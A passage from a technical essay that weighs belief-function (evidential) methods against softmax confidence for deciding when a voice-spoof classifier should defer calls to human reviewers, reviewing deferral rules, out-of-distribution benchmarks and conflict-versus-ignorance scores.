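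Smets instead turned the masses into betting probabilities and applied the ordinary rule. The expected loss from answering "genuine" is 0.184 on call A and 0.266 on call B, so the bank accepts both. He argued that decisions based on probabilities avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose whatever happens.

But betting probabilities depend on how finely the designer divides the list of answers. If the bank replaced "spoofed" with five kinds of spoof, "genuine" would get only one-sixth of the ignorance mass on call A instead of half. The expected cost would rise from 0.184 to 0.307, and the bank would defer the call without having learned anything about it. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* notes that designers often overlook the choice of how to divide the list.

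Jean-Yves Jaffray's axioms lead to a version of the Hurwicz criterion. One of them requires that the value of a set of possible outcomes depend only on its best and worst members, which rules out Smets's averaging. The axioms do not determine the pessimism index, which may even vary with the outcomes at stake. Denœux and Shenoy, in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019), give each option an interval within the range from its lower to its upper expected utility. This settles more comparisons than interval dominance does, but someone still has to supply parameters for the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity.

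### Rejection for distance and for ambiguity

Separating two reasons for deferral predates evidential networks. Dubuisson and Masson (1993) distinguished ambiguity rejection (Chow's rule), for inputs that fit several known classes about equally well, from distance rejection, for inputs that fit none of them. They detected the second kind of input by setting a threshold on its overall probability density.

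Suppose typical calls have a density of about 1, and a fire alarm has a density of 0.001 among spoofed calls and 0.0001 among genuine ones. If the labels are equally common, Bayes's rule gives "spoofed" a probability of 0.91, because this probability depends only on the ratio of the densities. Chow's rule with $c=0.3$ therefore accepts the verdict, but a threshold on the density rejects the call. Distance rejection needs no belief functions, so a method that uses ignorance mass to detect unfamiliar inputs should also have to outperform a density threshold.

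In 1997 Denœux suggested handling both cases by adding an "unknown" class that has no training examples. His software for evidential classifiers implements this, and his introduction to the package illustrates it with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for an ordinary rejection. Calling an input "unknown" has a loss of 0 if it belongs to no known class and 0.22 otherwise.

If the bank example includes a third answer, "neither", these losses lead to different actions for the two calls that softmax could not tell apart. For the two seconds of static, Dempster's rule left 0.818 on Θ. Smets's betting probabilities assign a third of this to "neither", so answering "neither" has an expected loss of 0.16, less than the 0.20 for ordinary rejection. For the suspicious minute of speech, only 0.111 was on Θ, so answering "neither" has an expected loss of 0.212 and ordinary rejection is the better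 action.

This is a clear case of a decision rule using the difference between ignorance and conflict, as premise 2 requires, but it depends on the combination rule. Yager's rule puts 0.68 on Θ for the speech, and the bank would then answer "neither" to both calls.

Once the two kinds of rejection are separate, the bank can handle each differently. When a call is rejected for ignorance, the bank could, besides asking the caller to ring back, pass the call to someone who knows unusual voices, or collect and label similar calls for the next round of training. When a call is rejected for conflict, a fraud specialist could examine what each detector responded to and decide which one to discount, or ring the customer's registered number to get evidence from a third source.

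Dempster's rule does not imply that new evidence will help more in cases of ignorance than in cases of conflict. Weights of evidence add up, so a third, independent detector that gives a support of 0.8 to "spoofed" lowers the softmax probability of "genuine" from 0.731 to 0.352 on both call A and call B. The reason to ask the first caller to ring back is practical. A better line is likely to produce much stronger evidence, while a second recording of a synthetic voice would probably contain the same artefacts.

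Ignorance mass also doesn't always indicate distance, as the fifty-year-old heart patient near both cutoffs showed. More training examples like him would not help much, but a different medical test might.

### Answering with a set of classes

Tong and colleagues followed the prototype layer of their network with one that computes the expected utility of every possible answer. An answer can be one class or a set of classes such as {cat, dog}. Answering with all of Θ is equivalent to rejection.

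The utilities depend on a tolerance for imprecision, γ, between 0.5 and 1. Predicting only the correct class has a utility of 1. When γ is 0.8, a pair of classes that includes the correct one has a utility of 0.8, and a set of three that includes it has a utility of 0.68. The network uses a pessimism index to combine the lower and upper expected utilities, and Tong and colleagues tuned this index on the training set for each γ. The method for choosing sets comes from Ma and Denœux's *Partial classification in the belief function framework*.

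With only two labels, the set containing both is the whole frame and has a utility of γ. For ordinary probabilities, setting γ to 0.7 then gives exactly Chow's rule with a deferral penalty of 0.3. With more classes, a set-valued answer can be more useful than deferring. For example, {replayed, synthetic} is enough to refuse a call.

Tong and colleagues tested the design on small photographs (CIFAR-10), short recordings of city sounds (UrbanSound 8K) and sentences in which the network had to identify the relationship between two terms (SemEval-2010 Task 8). For each task they compared three softmax networks with versions of the same networks that used the new layers. The last two columns show how often the evidential classifier answered with several classes.

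| Task | Softmax accuracy (%) | Evidential accuracy (%) | Sets at γ = 0.7 (%) | Sets at γ = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 89.6, 93.5, 99.2 | 89.8, 93.6, 99.1 | 1.8 | 22.7 |
| City sounds | 71.3, 71.6, 72.1 | 72.6, 72.8, 73.0 | 9.7 | 55.6 |
| Sentences | 82.6, 83.5, 83.7 | 83.5, 84.3, 84.4 | 8.6 | 52.8 |

The new layers thus lowered accuracy very little at worst, and raised it by about one percentage point on sounds and sentences. When the networks could answer with sets, the evidential ones generally achieved higher average utility. One exception was the photographs at a γ of 0.7, where they gave sets for some images that they would have classified correctly with a single class.

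Tong and colleagues tested novelty by giving the photograph networks handwritten digits and images from other classes, the sound networks spoken digits, and the sentence networks new kinds of relationship. They counted how often each network assigned an input to Θ. With γ between 0.7 and 0.9, the evidential photograph networks assigned outliers but only a few familiar images to Θ, while the softmax networks did not reject outliers in this way. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The evidential networks rejected more of the digits than of the unfamiliar photographs, which look more like the training data.

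This is encouraging for ignorance mass, but the bank needs a slightly different comparison. Tong and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same utilities, so at any given γ one could simply be more cautious than the other. A bank would set a separate threshold for each network so that both rejected the same share of familiar calls, then compare how many outliers each caught. The p-values show that the networks behaved differently, but not that ignorance mass ranks outliers better than softmax confidence does.

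The training loss does not particularly reward ignorance either. With full pessimism, it is lower for masses of 0.5 on each of two classes than for 0.4 on each and 0.2 on Θ. The high ignorance mass on outliers comes from the prototypes, whose support decreases with distance.

### Scaling up to a thousand classes

Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, and each further class roughly doubles the number. Tong and colleagues reduced the number of sets by considering only those made up of classes that the network tended to confuse. *An Evidential Deep Network Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory for Large Dataset*, by Deregnaucourt, Lechervy and colleagues, presents a faster method. It sorts the classes by expected utility, adds them to the answer one at a time as long as the answer's utility rises, and then compares the result with Θ. This made it possible to use ImageNet, a collection of photographs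 in 1,000 classes.

In a single run on ImageNet, their network was 77.65 per cent accurate and a softmax network was 77.77 per cent accurate. With γ between 0.75 and 0.95, their network gave larger sets and had a lower average utility than the softmax network. It assigned out-of-distribution photographs of house numbers to Θ more often than the softmax network did. Both networks rarely assigned familiar images to Θ.

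Deregnaucourt and colleagues also replaced the prototypes with several "experts", each of which computes a mass function from the same features, and combined these functions by Dempster's rule. Changing the number of experts made little difference, which the researchers attribute mainly to having no guarantee that the experts are independent. Replacing the prototypes also removes the built-in link between distance and ignorance, although the experts may still assign more mass to Θ for unfamiliar images, as they apparently did here.

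### Learning to defer

All the rules so far assign human review a fixed cost, which is reasonable if the reviewer is equally reliable on every call. A cost of 0.3, for example, could consist of 0.2 for the reviewer's time and 0.1 for getting one call in ten wrong. But people find some calls harder than others, and these are not always the calls that are hard for the monitor.

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that takes this into account. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the human decides input $x$ correctly, and $r$ the cost of her time. If an error costs 1, the monitor should defer when

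$$r+1-h(x)<1-p_{\max}(x)$$

Suppose that $r$ is 0.1. Call A has a poor line, so the reviewer would be right 60 per cent of the time, while call B goes to a fraud specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time. The expected loss from deferring is 0.5 on A and 0.2 on B, compared with 0.269 on either call if the monitor decides. The bank should therefore defer B and not A, the reverse of the pessimistic rule's decision.

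The result would change if the reviewer could ask caller A to call back, because $h$ would then be the reviewer's accuracy after the second call. Whether ignorance is a good reason to defer depends on what the human can do to reduce it. If she hears only the same two seconds of static, she may do no better than the monitor.

According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the foundational methods learn a classifier and a deferral rule together, while some later ones add a deferral rule to a fixed classifier. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most work considers one model and one human, and learns the rule offline from labelled data and past human decisions. Recent research relaxes these assumptions by considering a population of experts (*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*,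 2025) or experts who change over time (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026).

Past decisions help little with a kind of input that neither the model nor the reviewer has seen. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates both class probabilities and the usefulness of each expert, but its analysis assumes that inputs in deployment come from a fixed distribution and that the training data include the experts' answers. On an out-of-distribution call, the estimates of $p_{\max}$ and $h$ may both be wrong. Ignorance mass could complement learning to defer by flagging calls unlike those the rule was trained on, but only if it reliably rises on such calls.

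### Limited reviewer time

Reviewers also have limited time, so the cost of deferring a call depends on how many are already waiting. Saketos and colleagues model this as a queue. At each step, a language model answers a question with a certain confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts. If $M$ is the full cost of one more deferral, including the delay it causes later, and $c_e$ is the cost of an error, the system should defer when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

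$$\tau=1-\frac{M}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule with a deferral cost that changes with the queue. Suppose an error costs 1, a review costs 0.3, each waiting call costs 0.01 per step, and staff finish one call every two steps on average. If nine calls are waiting and no more arrive, adding a tenth raises the expected waiting cost by 0.2. Deferral then costs 0.5 in total, so the confidence threshold falls to 0.5, and with two labels the monitor should decide every call itself. Even the pessimist would now accept call A, because its upper loss of 0.368 is below the cost of deferral.

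If staff can review only a fixed share of calls, which calls they review depends on how the calls are ranked, not on the exact cost. For masses read from a two-class softmax output, the pessimistic ranking is nearly the same as the softmax ranking among confident calls. At a confidence of 0.95, for instance, the upper loss must be between 0.050 and 0.053.

The system that Saketos and colleagues propose also accounts for ignorance, by using a lower bound on the model's accuracy at each confidence level. The bound is zero before any expert reviews and rises as they accumulate. The model's accuracy isn't known in advance, and the right answer is available only for questions an expert has reviewed. If the system used a simple average instead, a few lucky answers could make it stop deferring, and it would then stop collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

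Over a planned 50,000 questions, their formula gives a lower bound of about 0.42 after 19 correct answers out of 20, and about 0.91 after 950 out of 1,000. This measure of ignorance shrinks with more data, unlike the vacuity of many evidential networks. But it applies to a confidence level, not to an individual input, so if a new kind of call received high confidence, the system would treat it like the familiar calls at that level.

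Saketos and colleagues tested their system on mathematical and medical questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when experts were slower. In their model, experts are always right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* lists over-reliance on imperfect experts as a risk of any deferral system, along with unclear accountability when a model and a human share a decision.

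The experiments by Denœux, Tong and colleagues, and Deregnaucourt and colleagues measured classifiers' answers without involving human reviewers, so they can't show whether people decide better when they see ignorance and conflict separately. A bank could test this by giving two groups of staff the same deferred calls, showing one group a single confidence score and the other both numbers, and comparing their errors and the time they took. Staff would also need a way to act on the difference between ignorance and conflict, such as asking for a better recording, rather than having to choose between "genuine" and "spoofed".

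## Whether ignorance mass rises on out-of-distribution inputs

Deferring on ignorance mass is useful only if that mass is high on unfamiliar calls. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that ignorance mass picks out unfamiliar calls better than softmax confidence does. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the results depend a good deal on which test images and softmax baseline the experimenters choose.

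### How an OOD benchmark works

Researchers train a classifier on one data set, then run it on test images from that set and images from a second set. Each image gets a score, such as its ignorance mass, and the AUROC measures how well the score ranks images from the second set above those from the first. The second set usually shows objects whose classes aren't in the frame, so the classifier can't label them correctly and should defer to a human.

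*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 uncertainty methods in this way, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as familiar data. The two far-OOD sets contain textures and photographs of plant and animal species. One near-OOD set contains 49,000 images from the classes easiest to confuse with ImageNet's. The other, NINCO, has 5,879 images, which its compilers inspected one by one because earlier OOD sets had turned out to contain ImageNet objects. The paper reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately because an average over all four sets could hide a failure on the near ones.

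### What a fair softmax baseline includes

The simplest baseline is the largest softmax probability. According to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, it still competes with the best methods on difficult benchmarks. The same network also provides other scores at no extra cost. In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score because, as *VOLTA* (2026) explains, softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high on OOD inputs. For logits $z_k$, the energy is

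$$E=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 0 and 0 have an energy of −0.69, and logits of 9 and 9 have an energy of −9.69. The energy score therefore separates two calls to which softmax gives the same probability of one half, and it does so without belief functions.

The energy score is also closely related to vacuity. If an evidential network computes its evidence as $e^{z_k}$, then $S=K+e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the energy, so the vacuity $K/S$ rises whenever the energy rises. The two scores then rank all calls identically and have the same AUROC. Other formulas for the evidence, such as ReLU, change the ranking somewhat. If vacuity beats softmax confidence in an experiment, it may do so simply because it uses the overall level of the logits, so the comparison should include the energy score of an ordinary classifier.

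A deep ensemble, which is several softmax networks trained from different random initial weights, is a stronger baseline but needs more computation. If half the networks give a probability near one that a call is genuine and half give a probability near zero because they classify it as spoofed, the average is about one half, as it would be if every network gave one half. The networks disagree only in the first case, and their disagreement can act as a measure of ignorance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ensembles often improve calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) under moderate shifts but can still make confident errors under severe ones.

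The baseline networks also need to be trained separately in the ordinary way, because evidential training changes a network's confidence as well as adding a vacuity score. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned evidential networks on five examples of each CIFAR-100 class and used photographs of house numbers as OOD images. At one penalty setting, their extra loss term raised the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882. They scored each image by one minus its largest mean probability, so the result is evidence that the extra term improved training, but it does not test vacuity.

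### Networks that predict belief in sets

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, trained networks to output a belief for sets of classes as well as for single classes. The network can therefore represent evidence that narrows the answers without settling on one, which Dirichlet-based networks can't do. Suppose the bank's labels are "genuine", "replayed" and "synthetic", and the network outputs beliefs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for them and 0.8 for the set {replayed, synthetic}. The belief in a set includes the masses of its members, so the mass on the set itself is

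$$0.8-0.2-0.3=0.3$$

The four masses add up to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to Θ.

The network covers only some of the possible sets of classes. To choose them, Manchingal and colleagues took features from an ordinary trained classifier, reduced them to three dimensions, fitted an ellipsoid around each class, and kept the sets whose ellipsoids overlapped most. In addition to the single classes, this gave 20 sets for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet.

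During training, the target belief for a set is 1 if the set contains the correct class and 0 otherwise. The network computes each belief separately, and the loss scores each one as a yes-or-no prediction. Two small penalties discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than one. If violations remain after training, a correction sets negative masses to zero and assigns any remaining mass to Θ.

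Suppose the training data contain a million nearly identical recordings, half replayed and half synthetic. This loss is lowest when the belief in each label is 0.5 and the belief in the pair is 1, which leaves a mass of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the pair. For every familiar input, the best output likewise puts all its mass on single classes, however few examples the network has seen. Mass appears on larger sets only when the network's belief in a set differs from the sum of its beliefs in the classes it contains. This may well happen more often on unfamiliar inputs, which would make the mass on larger sets a useful alarm, but not a measure of how much evidence the network has.

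The table shows the AUROCs that Manchingal and colleagues report. The in-distribution data are CIFAR-10 in the first two columns, handwritten digits in the next two, and ImageNet in the last. The Bayesian networks average over many plausible sets of weights.

| Network | House numbers | Scenes | Clothing | Japanese characters | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 0.604 |
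| Ensemble of five | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.958 | 0.554 |
| Bayesian (LB-BNN) | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.897 | 0.956 | 0.411 |
| Bayesian (FSVI) | 0.806 | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.917 | 0.506 |
| Single softmax | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.945 | 0.543 |

The random-set network comes first in every column, but its lead over the ensemble is only about 0.01 to 0.03 outside ImageNet. Manchingal and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary across runs, so the smallest leads could be noise. The single softmax network looks like a poor baseline on ImageNet. It was about as accurate as the ensemble, but its average entropy on familiar photographs was 6.4, compared with 1.5 for the ensemble. Its probabilities were therefore far too spread out for a classifier that is right 79 per cent of the time.

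None of these AUROCs uses ignorance mass. The random-set network's score is the entropy of its betting probabilities, which divide the mass on each set among that set's members. The results therefore show that training on sets can make the entropy of a network's probabilities more informative.

The width of the interval from belief to plausibility comes closer to measuring ignorance. For the most probable class, this width is the total mass on all sets that contain the class and at least one other, including Θ. It averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10, 0.260 on house numbers and 0.587 on scenes, so it rose strongly on far-OOD images. In the ImageNet test, it averaged 0.238 on familiar photographs and 0.272 on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult OOD set, with standard deviations of about 0.27 for both. These two distributions overlap so much that the width would be of little use to a deferral rule in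 this case.

### A comparison by other researchers

Hofman and colleagues did not develop evidential deep learning, though one of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, co-wrote the objection by Bengs and colleagues. They ran each method three times and scored it by the epistemic uncertainty measure from its original paper, presumably vacuity for Sensoy's evidential network. The table gives the average AUROCs for some of the methods.

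| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Softmax, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Sensoy's evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

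The evidential network was worse than the single softmax network at ranking OOD images in all four columns. On ImageNet the gap is about 0.04, many times the variation between runs. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 the gap is within that variation. Temperature scaling, which only divides the logits by one fitted number, widened the softmax network's lead. PostNet, another Dirichlet-based method, scored only 0.547 and 0.564 on ImageNet.

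Poor training could explain part of this. Pandey and colleagues had found that evidential networks with ReLU units learn badly when there are many classes, and ImageNet has a thousand. Better training might close the gap, but a bank that adopted the standard method would still have it.

The credal wrapper gives more support to the idea behind ignorance mass. It records the lowest and highest probability that an ensemble's members give each class. Belief and plausibility are also lower and upper bounds on a probability, so the wrapper's output is similar to a belief function. The wrapper beat the deep ensemble in every column, by 0.008 to 0.024. But Hofman and colleagues also found that the formula for uncertainty can matter more than the method. When they replaced the ensemble's entropy-based score with one based on the most probable class, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.901 to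 0.799. The wrapper's advantage could therefore come from its formula.

The density method shows why near-OOD and far-OOD results should be reported separately. Like Denœux's prototypes, it depends on how close an input's features are to those of the training data. On ImageNet, it scored higher than the single softmax network on far-OOD images but almost 0.1 lower on near-OOD ones.

### Unknown particle jets

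*Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification* (Khot, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated jets, the sprays of particles that physicists observe after collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A classifier has to tell whether each jet was started by a light quark, a gluon, a top quark, or a W or Z boson. Khot and colleagues left some kinds of jet out of the training data, then checked whether vacuity was higher on those kinds.

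When top quarks were missing, the best evidential network had an AUROC of 0.756, against 0.766 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.656 for MC dropout, which runs one network ten times while randomly switching off some of its units. When top quarks and both bosons were missing, the evidential network had 0.714, the ensemble 0.741 and MC dropout 0.693. The ensemble's accuracy and AUROC in this test are identical to its results with only the bosons missing, so one pair may be a copying error. The evidential network scored slightly lower than the ensemble, but it needs only one run per jet and so uses a tenth as much computation.

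The results depend heavily on the penalty against evidence for wrong classes. Without it, the evidential network's AUROC was 0.380 with top quarks missing, worse than chance, but 0.824 with the bosons missing, the best result of any method in that test. With a penalty weight of 0.1, both figures were 0.701. Khot and colleagues caution that without the penalty all the vacuities were close to zero and rather noisy. Choosing the best weight for each test would require knowing in advance which jets were missing.

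They also found why vacuity did not do better. Quark jets and gluon jets look very similar, and the networks gave many of them high vacuity even though the training data contained plenty of both. These familiar jets therefore had about the same vacuity as the unknown ones. This is expected from Sensoy's squared-error loss when inputs are familiar but ambiguous. In a bank, familiar calls that the monitor can't label would fill the queue meant for unfamiliar ones.

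Vacuity was better at finding mistakes on familiar jets. With all five kinds in the training data and the penalty at full weight, it ranked wrongly classified jets above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.822, while accuracy fell from 80.6 to 79.0 per cent. The ensemble's score, which was the spread of its members' predictions, had an AUROC of 0.772. Khot and colleagues did not test softmax confidence, which might have done better on ambiguous jets because it is low whenever two labels are about equally probable.

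### Four answers scored as five

McNamara traced some of the highest OOD scores for evidential language models to the number of classes in the vacuity formula. McNamara fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B to choose among four answers to science questions, and used vacuity to detect questions from other collections. The published code McNamara checked counted five possible answers for some OOD collections, although nearly all their questions had four. This setting seems to have started in an earlier project's code and spread to at least two later projects.

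McNamara also proves two propositions about changing the number of answers.

The first concerns a change that applies to all questions. If every question, familiar or OOD, gets $m$ extra answers with no evidence, a vacuity of $u$ becomes

$$u'=\frac{u\,(K+m)}{K+m\,u}$$

With $K=4$ and $m=1$, vacuities of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.122 and 0.556. A higher $u$ always gives a higher $u'$, so the questions stay in the same order and the AUROC and AUPR don't change.

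The second concerns a change that applies only to the OOD questions. If $S$ stays fixed while the number of answers rises from $K_{ID}$ to $K_{OOD}$, every OOD vacuity is multiplied by $K_{OOD}/K_{ID}$, which is 1.25 for five answers against four. For example, suppose three familiar questions have vacuities of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48, and three OOD questions have the same values. The AUROC is 0.5. Multiplying the OOD vacuities by 1.25 raises them to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the AUROC becomes 1. The mistake inflates AUROC most when the two groups overlap most, so it raises the score of a useless detector more than that of a good one.

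McNamara confirmed both propositions on ARC-C, a set of harder science questions. With four answers for both groups, the AUROC was 0.581. Raising the number for the OOD group alone increased the AUROC to 0.851 with five answers and 0.926 with eight. When both groups had the same number of answers, from five to eight, it stayed at exactly 0.581.

The next table shows the AUROC of vacuity in the published code before and after the correction. The bottleneck variant adds a loss term that limits how much information, and therefore evidence, the model retains about each question.

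| OOD questions | Standard, 5 against 4 | Standard, 4 against 4 | Bottleneck, 5 against 4 | Bottleneck, 4 against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science (ARC-E) | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| Harder science (ARC-C) | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| Mathematics (MMLU) | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

The common-sense questions have five answers, so McNamara had to remove those whose correct answer was the fifth, which also changed the test set. For mathematics, the published code had always used four answers, and McNamara tried five only to measure the effect.

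The second proposition does not describe the change exactly, because in this code the fifth answer also received some real evidence from the model. The extra answer also lowered the largest class probability on OOD questions, which inflated the confidence baseline as well as vacuity. After the correction, both scores detected the science and common-sense questions only weakly.

A separate implementation showed the same pattern, with corrected AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.545 on the easier science questions. The exact AUROCs are less certain, because McNamara trained each model only once and the bottleneck variant's result for mathematics fell from 0.865 to 0.723 in that implementation. The mistake can't arise in the same way in the image benchmarks above, because a classifier there has the same number of outputs for every image.

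A low score on ARC is not necessarily a failure, because ARC consists of science questions, like the training data, and the model may answer many of them correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point that a language model that flags every unfamiliar legal question avoids false confidence but may be useless.

### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar features

OOD detection aims to find out whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues object in principle to most methods because they test for something else. Feature-based methods test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based methods test whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. Training doesn't reward a classifier for learning to recognize a different source unless that helps it tell the known classes apart.

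They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', because the network had not needed to learn what separates the two animals. A standard measure of distance between features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The same could happen to the bank customer who speaks through an electronic device. If the monitor has learned to recognise synthesisers by a steady electronic tone, her voice's features may match those of familiar spoofs, and the monitor would confidently reject her.

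This part of the objection applies fully to ignorance mass. Evidential networks, Denœux's prototypes and random-set networks all compute their masses from the features, so two inputs with the same features get the same masses. An ensemble has more chances to tell the inputs apart, since its members may learn different features, but they all train on the same labels and so may all miss the same difference.

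To estimate how much error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a detector on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real monitor could do in advance. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, the detector's AUROC on a near-OOD version of ImageNet was below 0.95. They call the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 irreducible for any method that uses these features. This slightly overstates the result, because their detector was linear and a more flexible one might separate the images better.

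Another part of the objection is that uncertainty about the label differs from unfamiliarity with the input. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier should be uncertain which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar photographs with OOD ones, the AUROC of logit-based scores fell to about 0.6. In theory, ignorance mass avoids this problem, because a photograph with strong evidence for two labels should have high conflict and low ignorance. But the particle jets show that a trained network can still assign high ignorance mass in such cases.

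Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity to use. With unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes on all inputs, including OOD ones. In their experiment with three classes, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. This argument has less force against masses that depend on distance, because a prototype's support fades far from the prototype however many recordings the bank collects. The argument may also have less force against vacuity, but only because vacuity hardly responds to the amount of data in many evidential networks, which is itself a weakness.

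The objection applies to softmax confidence as much as to ignorance mass, so it doesn't show which is better, but it does rule out a general guarantee for either. The AUROCs above 0.9 show that features often reveal unfamiliarity, but whether they do so for a new kind of call depends on what the network happened to learn from the known labels.

### Far-OOD and near-OOD inputs

For far-OOD inputs, there is reasonable support for the first half of premise 3, that ignorance mass rises. Ignorance mass, or something close to it, rose on digits shown to Tong's photograph networks, on scenes shown to random-set networks and on mathematics questions. The evidence that it detects such inputs better than other scores is weak. The standard evidential network did worse than a single softmax network on ImageNet, and the random-set network did better only when scored by the entropy of its betting probabilities.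 None of these experiments shows ignorance mass beating the energy score of a separately trained classifier. To catch fire alarms, a bank should therefore try the energy score on its existing monitor before it trains a new one.

For near-OOD inputs, the evidence is mostly against the idea that ignorance mass rises. Vacuity was close to chance on the easier science questions, the random-set network's intervals were hardly wider on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet, and the standard evidential network again did worse than softmax. The credal wrapper did best of the methods in the table, but its AUROC of 0.80 on ImageNet means that in a fifth of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image gets the higher uncertainty score. The bank may also be measuring the wrong thing if it checks only whether the score rises for unfamiliar accents. The monitor doesn't need to defer callers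 it labels correctly, so the useful test is whether the score is high on the calls it gets wrong.

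## Whether conflict and ignorance point to different faults

A score that rises on unfamiliar calls isn't enough for the bank to decide how to handle them. The bank needs ignorance to rise when a recording holds too little evidence, so that it can ask the caller to ring back, and conflict to rise when the evidence is contradictory, so that it can pass the caller to a fraud specialist. The particle jet results are already a reason to doubt that the two scores separate these faults, because vacuity was high on familiar jets that merely looked alike. A fair test of premise 4 therefore has to measure both ignorance and conflict on both kinds of fault.

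### The expected pattern

*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) shows the pattern researchers hope for in a small evidential network, using points from three overlapping classes. Prediction entropy was high both where the classes overlapped and far from the training data, so it could not distinguish the two situations. Vacuity was low throughout the region of the training data and high outside it, while dissonance was high along the boundaries between classes.

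Part of this contrast is arithmetic. Dissonance weights each class's belief by an average balance, which never exceeds 1, so dissonance can't exceed the total belief:

$$diss\le\sum_k b_k=1-u$$

An input with a vacuity of 0.9 therefore has a dissonance of at most 0.1, whatever the network has learned. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) goes further, stating that "a higher vacuity leads to a lower dissonance". This does not always hold, because a confident prediction has little of either.

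The pattern fails if the network finds evidence for several known classes in an unfamiliar input, because the input then appears as conflict. *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), in which a network learned new classes in stages, mostly did not show this failure. Vacuity was much better than dissonance at separating the classes the network had learned from those it had not yet seen. Dissonance was very low on most images and tended to be higher on the familiar ones.

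The names of the two quantities can also mislead. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, trained a network to output a separate plausibility for each class. With two labels, their formulas are

$$\text{confusion}=pl_g\,pl_s,\qquad \text{ignorance}=(1-pl_g)(1-pl_s)$$

If both labels have a plausibility of 0.9, confusion is 0.81 and ignorance is 0.01. If both have 0.1, the values are swapped. In a test with three artificial classes, confusion was high at the boundaries between classes and ignorance was high away from the data, as intended. But Fan and colleagues place ignorance on the empty set, where Smets's rule puts conflict. With two labels, their confusion is the mass on Θ, which most other researchers call ignorance. If the bank fed these masses into a monitor that treats $m(\Theta)$ as ignorance, the bank would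 wrongly ask the suspicious caller to ring back and send the call with static to the fraud specialist.

### Splitting a vision-language model's evidence

The largest test of premise 4 comes from Huang and colleagues, who applied Denœux's reading to four models that answer questions about images. These models generate their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's last layer turns a list of features into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each feature counts as evidence for or against each token.

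Let $w_j^+$ be the total weight of evidence for token $j$, $w_j^-$ the total weight against it, and $J$ the number of tokens. The two scores are

$$IG=\sum_j e^{-w_j^-},\qquad CF=\sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-$$

$$\eta_j^+=\frac{e^{w_j^+}-1}{\sum_l e^{w_l^+}-J+1},\qquad \eta_j^-=1-\frac{e^{-w_j^-}}{1-\prod_l(1-e^{-w_l^-})}$$

Here $\eta_j^+$ is the mass that the combined positive evidence gives to token $j$, and $\eta_j^-$ is how implausible the negative evidence makes that token. Their product is large when the evidence is strong both for and against the same token. The sum of these products over all tokens, CF, is the κ between the combined positive evidence and the combined negative evidence. Huang and colleagues average the conflict and ignorance scores over the tokens of an answer. The method needs no training. For one of the models, computing conflict added about 1 millisecond and computing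 ignorance about 5 milliseconds to an answer that took 96 milliseconds.

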